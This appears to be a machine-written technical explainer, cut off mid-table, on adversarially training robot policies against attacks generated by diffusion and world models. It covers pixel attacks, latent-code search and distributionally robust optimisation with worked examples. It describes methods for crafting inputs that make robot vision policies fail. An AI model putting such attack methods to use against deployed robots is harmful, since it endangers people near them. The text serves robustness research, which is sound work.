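# Adversarial training of robot control policies with generative models as attackers

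## Robot policies, generative models and the idea of a generated attack

A robot policy is a function, today usually a neural network, that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. Policies that work in the laboratory often fail after modest changes to the scene, such as a camera knocked out of place or an object in an unfamiliar spot. Adversarial training with generative models is meant to find such changes in advance and prepare the policy for them. A generative model, or generator, produces images, videos or trajectories that resemble its training data. An attacker, which here means the generator itself or a search that steers it, looks for outputs on which the policy fails. Engineers can then train the policy on those outputs.

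Suppose a robot arm sorts objects on a table, putting cups in a tray on the left and tins in a tray on the right. It has one camera above the table and another on its wrist.

### How a policy learns

At each moment the arm's policy receives an observation, made up of camera images and often joint positions, and returns an action, such as a small displacement of the gripper. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that also take a written instruction. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes the design these models share. A visual encoder turns the image into a list of feature vectors, a language model combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder converts the result into robot commands.

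Most VLAs learn by imitation. A person steers the arm through many sorting runs, a computer records every observation together with the action that followed, and training adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) = − Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁ … oₜ, l; θ)

Here π is the probability that the policy assigns to the person's action aₜ, given the observations so far and the instruction l. The loss is small when the policy would probably have done what the person did. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of a demonstrator. The arm acts and receives a reward (say, one point for each object in the right tray), and training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward. This takes far more trials than imitation, so much of the training happens in simulation.

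Neither objective specifies which parts of the image matter. If every demonstration took place on the same grey table under the same ceiling light, the policy may fit the training data equally well by tying its movements to the cup, the cup's shadow or the cup's usual distance from the table edge. If the lamp then moves, the shadow falls in a different place relative to the cup, and a policy that relies on the shadow can miss. Errors then grow, because a gripper that stops two centimetres short produces a next image that no demonstration contained. Many VLAs also compute a chunk of future actions from one observation and execute it before they take in another, so one misleading image can spoil several actions in a row.

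### What changed scenes do to current policies

The usual test bed is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many VLAs now score close to perfectly. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs on 40 of these tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. Success rates were 79 to 97 per cent without disturbances and 40 to 63 per cent with them. The drop is only partly visual, since 12 of the 22 disturbances affect the instruction, the joint readings, the commands or the scene. Covering part of the image did the most harm, reducing success to about a third of the normal rate. The effect of motion blur varied widely between policies, with one keeping 2 per cent of its normal success rate and another 69 per cent.

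*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) covers 17 policies and includes changes that occur while the arm is moving, which lowered performance by 26.5 percentage points on average. It also gives examples from a task in which the arm has to put a tin of soup in a basket. When the tin was in a new place, the arm still headed for the spot where the tin had usually stood during training, and it went through the same grasp when there was no tin at all. This looks like memorisation, though the paper does not claim that a few examples establish it.

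Changes in lighting alone may be a weaker threat than their popularity as an example suggests. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports that six models largely tolerated them, while the models' success rates averaged 58 per cent after changes to the camera and 60 per cent after changes to the robot. The single VLA in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost 1.6 points when the lighting changed and 78.8 when the camera position changed. However, the brightness and shadow disturbances of Chen and colleagues reduced the success rate of even π0.5, the best performer in their comparison, by almost a quarter. The results may differ because the benchmarks change the lighting by different amounts.

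All these figures come from simulation, but they show that different policies are vulnerable to different changes. This is the main argument for searching for the changes that damage a particular policy's performance instead of using a fixed list of test conditions.

### The pixel attack and the training loop built on it

The first attackers searched among pixels. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too slight for a person to notice made image classifiers give wrong answers. Three years later Huang and colleagues, among others, found the same weakness in reinforcement-learning policies that act on images, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, recount. Against the sorting arm, such an attack starts from a real camera image o and adds a pattern δ that solves

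maximise D(π(o + δ, l), a*) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where a* is the correct action, D measures how far the policy's output lies from it, and ε bounds the size of the pattern. A common bound lets each pixel move by at most 8 of its 256 brightness levels. With access to the network's parameters, the attacker can compute the gradient of D, that is, how much D rises when a given pixel becomes slightly brighter. It shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises D, clips any pixel that has passed the bound, and repeats. This procedure is gradient ascent.

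Adversarial training turns the attack into a supply of training data. For each batch of demonstrations, the training program runs the attack against the current policy and then updates the policy so that it returns the demonstrator's original action on the altered images. In symbols:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(π(o + δ, l; θ), a) ]

The update makes the old patterns less effective, so the program has to search again on the next batch. This kind of robustness can also reduce performance somewhat on ordinary inputs.

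An experiment by Gleave and colleagues shows why the search for attacks has to continue. They trained attackers to play against simulated humanoid robots whose policies received joint positions, not camera images. In one game, a runner must get past a blocker. The attacking blocker never stood up and lay contorted on the ground, but it won 86 per cent of rounds, against 47 per cent for a normal opponent. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner's policy, the runner won 99 per cent of rounds, so the attack worked through the runner's observations. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 per cent, so strange behaviour alone was not enough. Retraining the runner's policy protected it against that one attacker, but a second run of the attack found a new one that beat the retrained policy.

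A limit on pixel change is a poor test of which image changes a robot could encounter. If someone replaces the white cloth on the sorting table with a dark blue one, perhaps half the pixels change by more than 100 levels, far above a limit of 8. Moving a lamp shifts the edges of shadows and causes similar jumps. Yet the same limit allows a fine speckle, tuned pixel by pixel to the policy's parameters, that no ordinary lens and sensor would record. Gleave and colleagues give the example of driving: other road users can affect a car's camera image only by acting in the world, so they cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. *AdvDiff* (2023), a paper on attacks with diffusion models, adds that examples within such a limit are only a small fraction of all adversarial ones.

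Pixel attacks still show how sharply a policy can react to its input, and some related attacks work in the physical world. Li, Yin and colleagues describe small patches within the camera's view that cut task success by up to 100 per cent. However, a robot will encounter such a patch only if somebody makes one. The visual changes in *Colosseum V2* (2026), another VLA benchmark, are closer to what happens around a working robot: different table colours and textures, coloured light, stray objects and a displaced camera. Engineers can program such changes into a simulator one at a time, but a generative model can produce many more because it can depict combinations that nobody specified.

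### From noise to an image, and from a video to a world model

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which learn to undo the gradual destruction of a picture. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, give the standard formulation. During training, a program takes a picture x₀ and adds random noise over many steps:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · n

where n is fresh Gaussian noise and the small number βₜ sets how much of it enters at step t. After enough steps almost nothing of the picture remains. A neural network receives the noisy version and the step number, and learns to estimate the noise that the program mixed in.

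To generate a picture, the program runs this process backwards. It draws an array of random numbers, the initial noise, and passes it to the network, which estimates the noise in it. The program subtracts part of the estimated noise from the array and passes the result back to the network. After dozens of rounds, the array has become a picture. Some sampling methods add more random noise along the way. In deterministic methods, the initial noise and the prompt together determine the picture.

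To save computation, recent models compress each image into a much smaller array of numbers, called a latent code, and run the noising and denoising on that code. A decoder then turns the finished code back into pixels. The denoising network also takes another input, such as a text prompt, that steers which image the model generates.

A video model applies the same procedure to a sequence of frames. Given a sentence and a first frame, it generates a likely continuation of the scene. For use in robotics, engineers train it further on recordings that pair frames with the robot's actions, until it can predict the next frames from the past ones and a proposed action. The result is called a world model, and a policy can run inside it. The model supplies an image of the scene, the policy returns an action, the model generates what the cameras would record after that action, and the cycle repeats.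 A complete run of the policy is called a rollout, whether in a world model, in a simulator or on a real arm.

An attacker can use an edited image to test what the policy does at one moment. With a world model, the attacker can also simulate the consequences and vary how objects behave, so that a tin slips from the gripper or a cup rolls away. Mei and colleagues warn that video models also produce objects that appear, vanish or deform in ways that violate physics. A video can therefore be plausible, in the sense that the model gives it a non-negligible probability, and still show something impossible.

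### Where an attacker can intervene

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks on robot vision into digital ones, which alter pixel values, and physical ones, which alter the scene in front of the camera. A generated attack has features of both, because it reaches the policy as pixels but depicts a different scene. It can be made without rearranging any real objects, so nobody has confirmed that the real scene could look like that.

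The simplest way to steer a generator is through its text prompt. An attacker can ask an image-editing model for the sorting table with a checked cloth, or with a desk lamp on the left, run the policy on the resulting images and keep the descriptions that lead to failure. The attacker needs no access to the internals of either network, and a person can see from the descriptions what went wrong. However, text is too imprecise to specify the exact angle of a shadow.

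Attackers get finer control by editing an image's latent code. The attacker compresses a real photograph of the table into a code, changes the code by gradient ascent on the policy's error, and decodes it. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) optimises the codes of a ready-made diffusion model this way, without full diffusion sampling. This saves a good deal of computation, but it means that the denoising network, which has learned which pictures are likely, does not influence the result.

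An attacker can instead leave the generator unchanged and choose its initial noise. *AdvDiff* describes an early version, a search over the input noise of a generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator. With deterministic diffusion sampling, the attacker can trace the gradient of the failure back through all the denoising steps to the initial noise. *StressDream* (2026) optimises the initial noise of a video world model and compares this with classifier guidance, which applies the gradient during denoising. Every candidate still passes through the complete, unaltered generator, so the output should look like the generator's usual output as long as the chosen noise resembles an ordinary random draw.

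The last option is to change the generator's weights, the parameters it learned in training. Some methods that *AdvDiff* reviews add the adversarial loss to the generator's training, so that it then produces attacks directly. *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models* (2025) treats adversarial behaviour inside a diffusion model as a separate category from attacks on specific images. The extra computation comes mostly at the start, and each further attack then takes little more than an ordinary image, which helps if a policy needs thousands of them. But the weights also determine which images count as plausible, so changing them to produce attacks also changes the standard of realism.

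### Measuring, breaking and training

To measure the sorting arm's policy, an engineer estimates how often it will fail in the conditions it will face. This is an average, so it requires test scenes in roughly the proportions in which they will occur. A search for failures deliberately favors scenes where the policy fails, so its results don't give that average. If an attacker returns 50 scenes and the policy fails in all of them, the failure rate in daily use could still be one in ten or one in a million.

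To break the policy, an attacker only needs to find the scene within its limits where the policy performs worst. One convincing failure is enough to show that a weakness exists, and it may help the engineers decide where to look.

Generated scenes must meet more requirements when they are used for training, because each one needs a correct answer. The demonstrator's recorded action is still right if the attacker has changed only the tablecloth, but if it has moved the cup, that action sends the gripper to where the cup used to be, and somebody has to supply a new demonstration or a reward. The failure must also be one that a better policy could avoid. A policy can learn nothing from a picture in which the cup has dissolved into the background. Even when the scenes meet these requirements, a policy's success on its attacker's own scenes is little evidence that it can handle other disturbances.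 *STRONG-VLA* (2026), which uses a fixed list of 28 kinds of disturbance instead of a generator, keeps some of them out of training and uses them only for the test. A policy trained on generated attacks needs the same check, on scenes that its attacker did not produce.

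## How a limit on the attacker keeps its inputs useful

An attacker rewarded only for making the policy fail will rarely find scenes where the policy could have avoided the mistake. Researchers therefore limit how far the attacker may depart from ordinary scenes. The theory behind these limits is distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that looks for decisions that still work well when the probabilities of events are uncertain.

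### The game

Let L(θ, o) be the loss of a policy with parameters θ on an observation o, for example the distance between its action and the correct one. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over a reference distribution p, which may consist of recorded camera images or come from a generator fitted to them. The attacker replaces p with a distribution q that makes the average loss as large as possible, and training looks for the parameters that do best against it:

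minimise over θ [ max over q in Q of E_q[L(θ, o)] ]

E_q is the average over observations drawn from q, and Q is the set of distributions the attacker may choose from. A distribution, unlike a single worst image, also determines how often each scene appears in the training data.

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a newsvendor should order if he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf's set Q contained every distribution with that mean and variance. Such sets proved too broad, because very different distributions can share both numbers. For example, a frame of random speckle can have the same average brightness and contrast as a photograph of the sorting table. Later work, much of it from 2013 onwards, instead defined Q as the set of distributions close to a reference distribution.

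### What an unlimited attacker chooses

If Q contains every distribution, the attacker does best by putting all its probability on the observation with the highest loss. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) warn in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* that too large a set may contain distributions "on which no model can perform well". Such degenerate inputs defeat the policy, but training on them does not improve it.

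The crudest degenerate inputs are garbled images that show no recognisable scene. Michel and colleagues point out that if a generator supplies all the training examples and starts to produce unrealistic ones, the model being trained gets worse because it learns from invalid data. Real recordings can cause similar trouble if a few frames are corrupted, because those frames have a high loss and the attacker gives them more and more weight. *DORO* (2021) identifies sensitivity to outliers in the dataset as a direct cause of the poor and unstable results of distributionally robust training.

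Other degenerate inputs are sharp but show impossible events, such as a tin sinking through the table top. Each frame may look fine, so checking the quality of single images will miss the problem. Training a policy on such videos wastes effort on events it will never encounter.

A sharp, physically possible scene can still be useless for training because the task in it is impossible. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), an attacker places the walls of a maze that an agent must find its way through. An attacker rewarded only for the agent's failure tends to wall off the goal. The equivalent for the sorting arm is a tray beyond its reach. In other cases the task is still possible, but the recorded action is no longer correct, for example because the attacker has moved the cup. A policy that follows the cup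 to its new position then has a high loss, and the update trains the arm to ignore where the cup is.

### A price on improbable scenes

One remedy charges the attacker for departing from the reference distribution:

maximise over q: E_q[L(o)] − β · KL(q ‖ p)

where KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(o) · log( q(o) / p(o) )

The KL divergence is zero when q equals p, and it grows as q concentrates on scenes that are rare under p. The positive number β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence. An engineer could instead set a fixed maximum for the divergence, but Michel and colleagues found this intractable to enforce on a neural generator and used a penalty.

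For a fixed policy and a finite list of scenes, calculus gives the attacker's best response. The probabilities q(o) must add up to one, so we include a multiplier μ for that condition and set the derivative with respect to each q(o) to zero:

L(o) − β · [ log( q(o) / p(o) ) + 1 ] − μ = 0

Solving for q(o) gives

q*(o) = p(o) · exp( L(o) / β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(o) · exp(L(o)/β) over all scenes and makes the probabilities add up to one. To confirm that this is the maximum, we can rewrite the attacker's objective as

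β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ q*)

Z does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero when q = q* and positive otherwise, so q* scores higher than any other choice of q. Michel and colleagues use a similar rearrangement to train their attacker, a language model that assigns probabilities to text examples, by bringing its distribution closer to q*.

*Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) credits the exponential solution to Hu and Hong (2013) and notes that it changes only the weights of existing examples. If a scene has p(o) = 0, it also has q*(o) = 0, no matter how badly the policy would do there. When p consists of recorded images, the attacker can therefore only make some of them more frequent. Defining p with a generator instead lets the attacker use any image that the generator gives nonzero probability, which is the main reason to use one.

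### Three scenes and the choice of β

Suppose the sorting arm's camera records only three kinds of scene. Normal light has probability 0.90 and loss 0.1, dim light has probability 0.099 and loss 0.7, and a garbled frame has probability 0.001 and loss 1.0. At β = 0.2, the unnormalised weight for dim light is 0.099 · exp(0.7/0.2) ≈ 3.28. The weights for normal light and the garbled frame are 1.48 and 0.15, so dim light receives 3.28/4.91, or about 67 per cent, of the total weight.

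| | Normal light | Dim light | Garbled frame | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.16 |
| Attacker, β = 1 | 83% | 17% | 0.2% | 0.20 |
| Attacker, β = 0.2 | 30% | 67% | 3% | 0.53 |
| Attacker, β = 0.05 | under 0.01% | 20% | 80% | 0.94 |

At β = 1 the attacker barely changes the data, and the policy gets little extra practice in dim light. At β = 0.2 two thirds of the examples are dim, which is what an engineer would want. At β = 0.05 the average loss is by far the highest, but four fifths of the examples are useless, so an engineer who judged the attacker by average loss would pick the worst of the three settings.

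The change is so abrupt because the penalty multiplies the odds of one scene against another by exp(ΔL/β), where ΔL is how much higher the first scene's loss is. Dim light starts out 99 times as likely as the garbled frame, whose loss is 0.3 higher. That difference multiplies the garbled frame's odds by 4.5 at β = 0.2, but by about 400 at β = 0.05, which outweighs dim light's initial advantage. The two scenes are equally likely when β is about 0.065. The share of dim light peaks at 84 per cent, when β is about 0.12.

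β has to be small compared with the extra loss in the useful hard scenes, but not so small that the extra loss in a degenerate scene outweighs its rarity. Nobody knows these numbers in advance, and they change as the policy learns. If training brings the loss in dim light down from 0.7 to 0.2, the garbled frame's share at β = 0.2 rises from 3 to 8 per cent, even though the frame itself has not changed. A β that works at the start can therefore be too low later.

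Michel and colleagues added a safeguard for choosing between versions of a trained model. They estimated each attacker's divergence from held-out data and discarded any attacker whose divergence exceeded log 10, or about 2.3. An attacker that spreads its probability evenly over one tenth of the data has this divergence. In the three-scene example, the same threshold would accept β = 0.2, where the divergence is about 1.0, and reject β = 0.05, where it is 5.5. They based the threshold on preliminary experiments with text, so there is no reason to expect it to suit camera images.

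### Charging for distance instead of rarity

KL divergence ignores how similar two scenes are. If the recordings contain no lamp slightly dimmer than the usual one, a limit on KL divergence rules out that lamp just as it rules out pure noise. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) gives an example with three sets of objects that differ only in length. The lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre in the first set, 1 and 2 metres in the second, and 2 and 3 metres in the third. The KL divergence between any two of these sets is infinite. The Wasserstein distance, also known as a transport distance, is 1 between neighbouring sets and 2 between the shortest and the longest, so it reflects how much the lengths differ.

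Kuhn and colleagues explain transport distance with two piles of sand. It is the lowest cost of reshaping one pile into the other when the price of moving a grain depends on how far it travels. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, put a price γ on this distance and showed that the attacker's problem then splits into a separate search for each recorded example z₀:

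max over z of [ L(θ, z) − γ · c(z, z₀) ]

where c is the cost of moving the example from z₀ to z. This is close to the pixel attack, with a price on the change where the pixel attack has a fixed bound. If the loss varies smoothly and γ is high enough, the search has only one peak and gradient ascent finds it. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as usual. The guarantees cover small to moderate changes, since a low γ brings back the many local peaks that make a worst case hard to find.

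Whether this limit keeps images realistic depends on how c measures distance. If c adds up pixel differences, the limit permits faint speckle more readily than moved shadows, as the pixel attack's bound does. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, also object that the simplified versions used in practice allow many distributions inconsistent with the data. The resulting decisions are overcautious and do poorly on average.

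### Measuring distance inside a generator

A generator's latent code is a better measure of distance, because a small step in the code tends to change the scene in a way consistent with the training data. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) trains a variational autoencoder, a generator that turns a short random code into an image, on pairs of original and altered examples. The attacker may use any code whose norm is at most ε. If the pairs show the same table under different lamps, the permitted codes change the lighting, and an engineer does not have to describe these changes mathematically.

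Ren and Majumdar combined a latent space with a transport penalty in an attacker that changed the shapes of objects a simulated arm had to grasp. An autoencoder compressed each object into a code, and a small network learned to predict from the code how hard the object was for the current policy. They needed this predictor because the simulator did not supply gradients. The attacker moved each code to increase the predicted difficulty minus a penalty for the distance moved, and stopped after a set increase. The program then decoded the new objects, added them to the training set and retrained the policy, repeating this cycle for 30 rounds.

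They then tested three policies from each training method on a real arm with 40 common objects. Each policy trained against the attacker picked up 38 or 39 of them. Those trained on randomly assembled shapes picked up 36, and those trained without extra objects picked up 33 or 34. The test was small and so were the differences, but every policy trained against the attacker did better than the others. A separate simulated task, in which a pendulum with a camera had to swing upright, suggests why. When the researchers changed the codes at random instead of searching for difficult ones, performance fell to about the level of ordinary image augmentation, so the generator alone does not explain the gain.

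Ren and Majumdar also suggest that unrealistic objects can hinder training. Policies trained on the randomly assembled shapes scored 0.87 on the original training objects, compared with 0.89 for policies trained without extra objects. But this gap is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so it is weak evidence.

Wen and Yang's attacker may change a diffusion model's weights as long as the model's usual denoising loss on the real data stays below a threshold. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) and *3D-Learning* (2026) use the same kind of constraint. Wen and Yang prove that the constraint bounds KL(p ‖ q), the reverse of the KL(q ‖ p) penalty above. That penalty is infinite if the attacker uses a scene that the reference lacks. KL(p ‖ q) is instead infinite if the attacker drops a scene that the reference contains, so the attacker must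 keep covering the real data but may add new scenes.

A bound on KL(p ‖ q) does little by itself to exclude garbled images, so the method relies on the diffusion model's tendency to produce realistic ones. Suppose an attacker q draws 90 per cent of its images from the reference p and the rest from noise that the reference never contains. KL(q ‖ p) is infinite, but KL(p ‖ q) is only −log 0.9, or about 0.1. Wen and Yang's experiments covered predicting data series and classifying images, so they do not establish how the method would perform on a robot's camera images.

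### Filters and tests of solvability

A filter lets the attacker search freely and then discards bad samples. The filter in *DORO* drops the worst-fitting training examples at each update, according to *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024). In the three-scene example, removing the worst 0.1 per cent of observations eliminates the garbled frame, and the attacker then puts almost all its weight on dim scenes, even at β = 0.05. But removing the worst 10 per cent also eliminates every dim scene, because the filter uses only loss, which can be high both for useless examples and for ones the policy has yet to learn.

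To detect unsolvable scenes, Dennis and colleagues compared the policy with a second agent in the same environment. They rewarded the attacker for regret:

regret = reward of the second agent − reward of the policy

The attacker gets the most reward from a maze that the second agent can solve and the policy cannot. If the goal is walled off, both agents fail and the attacker gets nothing. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) instead restricts the attacker to environments where an agent could reach a benchmark reward after enough training. In a grid world and three simulated control tasks, agents trained this way withstood attacks within that limit better than agents trained with regret, random variation or an unrestricted attacker.

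Regret has weaknesses too. If the second agent can't yet solve a maze that has a solution, proposing that maze earns the attacker no reward. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) found in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that learning can also stop early. Once the policy reaches its lowest achievable worst-case regret, the attacker keeps choosing environments where regret can't be reduced further, even if the policy could still improve in others.

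### When the reference or the answer is wrong

Limits based on a generator, including the penalty on unusual initial noise in *StressDream*, hold the attacker to what the generator has learned, which may differ from what happens in the world. Suppose a video model shows a tin sinking into the table once in a thousand runs, and a real tin slips from the gripper equally often. If both events cause the same loss, the KL formula gives them the same share at every β. The attacker may even favor such errors, because a policy is likely to do badly on events missing from its demonstrations. Conversely, if nobody recorded the table in low evening sun, the generator may give that scene almost no probability, and the attacker will leave it out even though the robot will meet it.

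A realistic image can also be paired with the wrong action. Sinha and colleagues give the attacker an infinite penalty for changing an example's label, which makes sense only if the altered input still has the same correct answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that image classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes in handwritten digits also became insensitive to changes that turned one digit into another, and so changed the correct answer. An attack that exploited this could reduce their true accuracy to that of random guessing.

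In principle, a limit can cover the image and the action together. Michel and colleagues' attacker models each text jointly with its label, so a text with the wrong label should have a low probability under the reference distribution. An ordinary image editor models only images. It gives a photograph of the moved cup the same probability whichever action accompanies it, so a penalty on the image alone cannot detect a wrong action.

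## Early experiments on the gains and costs of training robots against attacks

Training a robot on images altered by an attack can make it worse at its ordinary tasks, even when every image is still labeled with the correct action. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, measured this loss on a physical robot and found that the robot performed best without such training.

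### A robot that follows its operator

The robot had four wheels, a camera and a laser scanner. Its operator switched it on and off with gestures, and while it was on it followed the operator from about a metre away. One network sorted camera images into "enable", "disable" and "idle". A second network turned each laser scan, a list of 541 distances, into one of seven movements.

The researchers trained the image network against pixel attacks with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step where the attack on the sorting arm took many:

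δ = ε · sign( ∂L/∂o )

The attack moves every pixel value by the full allowance ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The experiments used allowances of 1 and 2 on the 256-level scale, changes too small for people to see. A change of 2 levels made a network misclassify a stop gesture as a command to start.

| Allowance in training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on training images attacked with that allowance | Wrong switches in seven test scenarios |
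|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 98.4% | 99.7% | 2 |
| 1 | 92.8% | 52.0% | 2 |
| 2 | 71.9% | 32.5% | 18 |

An allowance of 1 lowered accuracy by 5.6 points without causing more mistakes on the robot. With an allowance of 2, the robot switched modes wrongly 18 times. That network also hadn't learned to resist the attack. Its accuracy under attack was 32.5 per cent, about what random guessing among three classes would give. The researchers had retrained only the last few layers of a network trained on ordinary photographs, so the earlier layers remained as easy to attack as before. This may explain part of the poor result.

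For the laser network they used a stricter method, which they call safety-domain training. The attacker chooses from a whole set D of possible scans instead of the close neighbourhood of a recorded one:

minimise over θ: average of L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ · average of [ max over x in Dⱼ of L(zⱼ, f(x)) ]

The first average covers the recorded scans xᵢ and their correct movements yᵢ. The second covers the sets, each containing scans with an obstacle less than 20 cm ahead, and zⱼ stands for any movement that is not forward. The weight λ sets the balance between safety and accuracy. The program computes an upper bound on the loss over each set instead of searching for a bad scan, so it can guarantee that a trained network will not drive into such an obstacle.

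At the mildest level, the guarantee covered scans in which three neighbouring rays hit something close. The second level required only one such ray, and the third also allowed a wider range of readings on the other rays. Accuracy on held-out scans was 84.7 per cent without a guarantee, and fell to 76.8, 73.4 and 53.2 per cent at the three levels. The robot completed all seven test scenarios without a guarantee, five at the first level, four at the second and none at the third. But the researchers could construct a scan that made the network without a guarantee drive the robot forward with a large object 10 cm in front of it. The failure in all seven scenarios resulted from imposing a formal guarantee, which ordinary adversarial training does not provide.

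### Where the new mistakes occur

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a robot's performance because the effect of a mistake depends on when it happens. For example, one misread image can switch the robot on. Lechner and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of error. Transient errors affect a single input even though the robot handles nearly identical inputs correctly, conditional errors are concentrated in one kind of situation, and systematic errors affect every input.

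Their main theorem concerns a network trained until its worst loss inside the protected sets is at most δ:

E[L | x inside a protected set] ≤ δ ≤ E[L | x outside all of them]

So the average loss is at least as high outside the sets as inside. If a training example influences only similar inputs, the additional errors should lie just beyond the edges of the sets. The laser network behaved this way. At the first two levels, it failed only while driving forward, for example around boxes and in a narrow hallway, where permitted scans resemble forbidden ones. In pixel training, each recorded image has its own small protected region, so the edges run through the whole space of images and errors can occur anywhere. The 18 wrong switches were spread over all seven scenarios.

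However, the theorem is weaker than it looks. Its second inequality follows almost directly from the assumptions that the total training loss is at least δ and that the loss on new data is no lower. It also compares two regions for the same network, so it does not prove that an ordinarily trained network would do better outside the sets. The evidence that adversarial training reduces performance comes from the experiments.

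### Larger networks and newer methods

A year later, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested whether newer techniques had removed the tradeoff. They trained 456 networks on three tasks. The techniques included larger networks, vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), smoother activation functions and a stronger penalty on large parameters. They also tried adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs both the network's input and its parameters during training.

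In the first task, a network steered a simulated car from camera images. The researchers trained networks with different limits on how much an attack could change the pixels. They tested each network at each limit on 200 drives in summer and winter, the seasons in the training data, and 200 in autumn or at night. Most networks trained without attacks completed all 200 drives in the familiar seasons. At the larger limits, no network drove safely even in those seasons, although the larger network and the transformer did better than the 440,000-parameter baseline. Adversarial training also led to more crashes in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn, so resistance to pixel noise did not help the networks handle a changed scene.

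The results on the gesture task were more mixed. A small transformer trained without attacks was the most accurate on a newly collected test set, at 94.1 per cent, but it withstood attacks on only 0.8 per cent of images. The largest transformer, trained with weight perturbation at an allowance of 8, scored 88.9 per cent on the new images and 89.7 per cent under attack. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighs the gains by an order of magnitude. But the same large transformer scored only 85.9 per cent without adversarial training, so the training caused no measurable loss in that network. The gap of about five points appears only in comparison with the best small network, though it may still matter because the robot seemed to need more than 90 per cent in the earlier trials.

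Some of the other robustness scores are misleading. At an allowance of 8, two large convolutional networks scored about 42 per cent on ordinary test images and 44 per cent under attack. A network that always returned "idle" would score 41 and 45 per cent, roughly the shares of idle images in the two datasets. The two networks had probably stopped using the image, which would make their output immune to attack but useless for controlling a robot.

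In the third task, the researchers enlarged the laser network to as much as sixteen times its original size. With the mildest guarantee, the network reached at most 78.7 per cent, just below the 80 per cent that the physical robot seemed to need. The largest version without a guarantee reached 85.2 per cent.

### Searching a generator for costly scenes

Agarwal and Chinchali (2022), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, attacked the content of the scene instead of individual pixels. Their robot's policy has three parts. A perception module compresses the camera image into a short code, and a planner turns this code into waypoints, the positions the robot should pass through. A model-predictive controller then uses a model of the robot's motion to calculate the accelerations and turns that follow the waypoints at the lowest cost:

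J = Σ (wₜ − sₜ)ᵀ Q (wₜ − sₜ) + Σ uₜᵀ R uₜ

Here wₜ is the waypoint at time t, sₜ is the position and speed the robot reaches, and uₜ is the control input. The matrices Q and R set the penalties for straying from the waypoints and for strong control inputs. Every part of the system, including the controller, is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in the scene would affect J.

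The attacker searches the latent code v of a variational autoencoder. The code has 20 numbers in the simplest task and 500 in the other two. A matrix A changes the code to v′, and the attacker adjusts A to minimise

−J(v′) + κ · ‖v′ − v‖²

The first term rewards scenes that are costly to control. The second charges for distance from the original scene, much as Ren and Majumdar's penalty did for the shapes of objects. For each training example that it selects, the program carries out these steps:

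1. It starts from the example's own code and a fresh matrix with random entries.
2. It applies the matrix to the current code, decodes the result into an image and runs the three parts of the policy to obtain J.
3. It changes the matrix by one gradient step on the loss above.
4. It stores the scene if J is the highest so far.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has taken K gradient steps, then adds the stored scene to the new dataset.

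K was 10 in the simplest task and 5 for a robot arm. Because each example has its own adversary, the searches can run in parallel. The program then retrains the perception module and the planner on the original and new examples together, while the controller stays fixed. It does only one round of this adversarial training and does not run a new search against the retrained modules.

Two details weaken the attack as a source of training data. The program uses the distance penalty in its gradient steps but chooses which scene to store by J alone, so it may keep a scene that is further from the original than necessary. J also rises when the robot has to swerve around an obstacle, even if the planner has found the best route. The attacker can therefore earn reward from costs that no planner could avoid. The regret measure of Dennis and colleagues addresses this second problem.

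The researchers chose the correct answers more carefully. When the attacker moved obstacles, a conventional planner that knew their positions calculated new waypoints. For runway images, which the attack mainly blurred, the researchers kept the original answers.

### Results on unfamiliar scenes

In the simplest task, a robot crossed a plane with elliptical obstacles. Agarwal and Chinchali tested it on 2,200 ordinary scenes, 2,200 with larger and closer obstacles, and 2,200 that the attacker had made from held-out examples, and counted the scenes with at least one collision.

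| Training data | Ordinary scenes | Larger, closer obstacles | Attacker's scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 389 | 585 | 1,058 |
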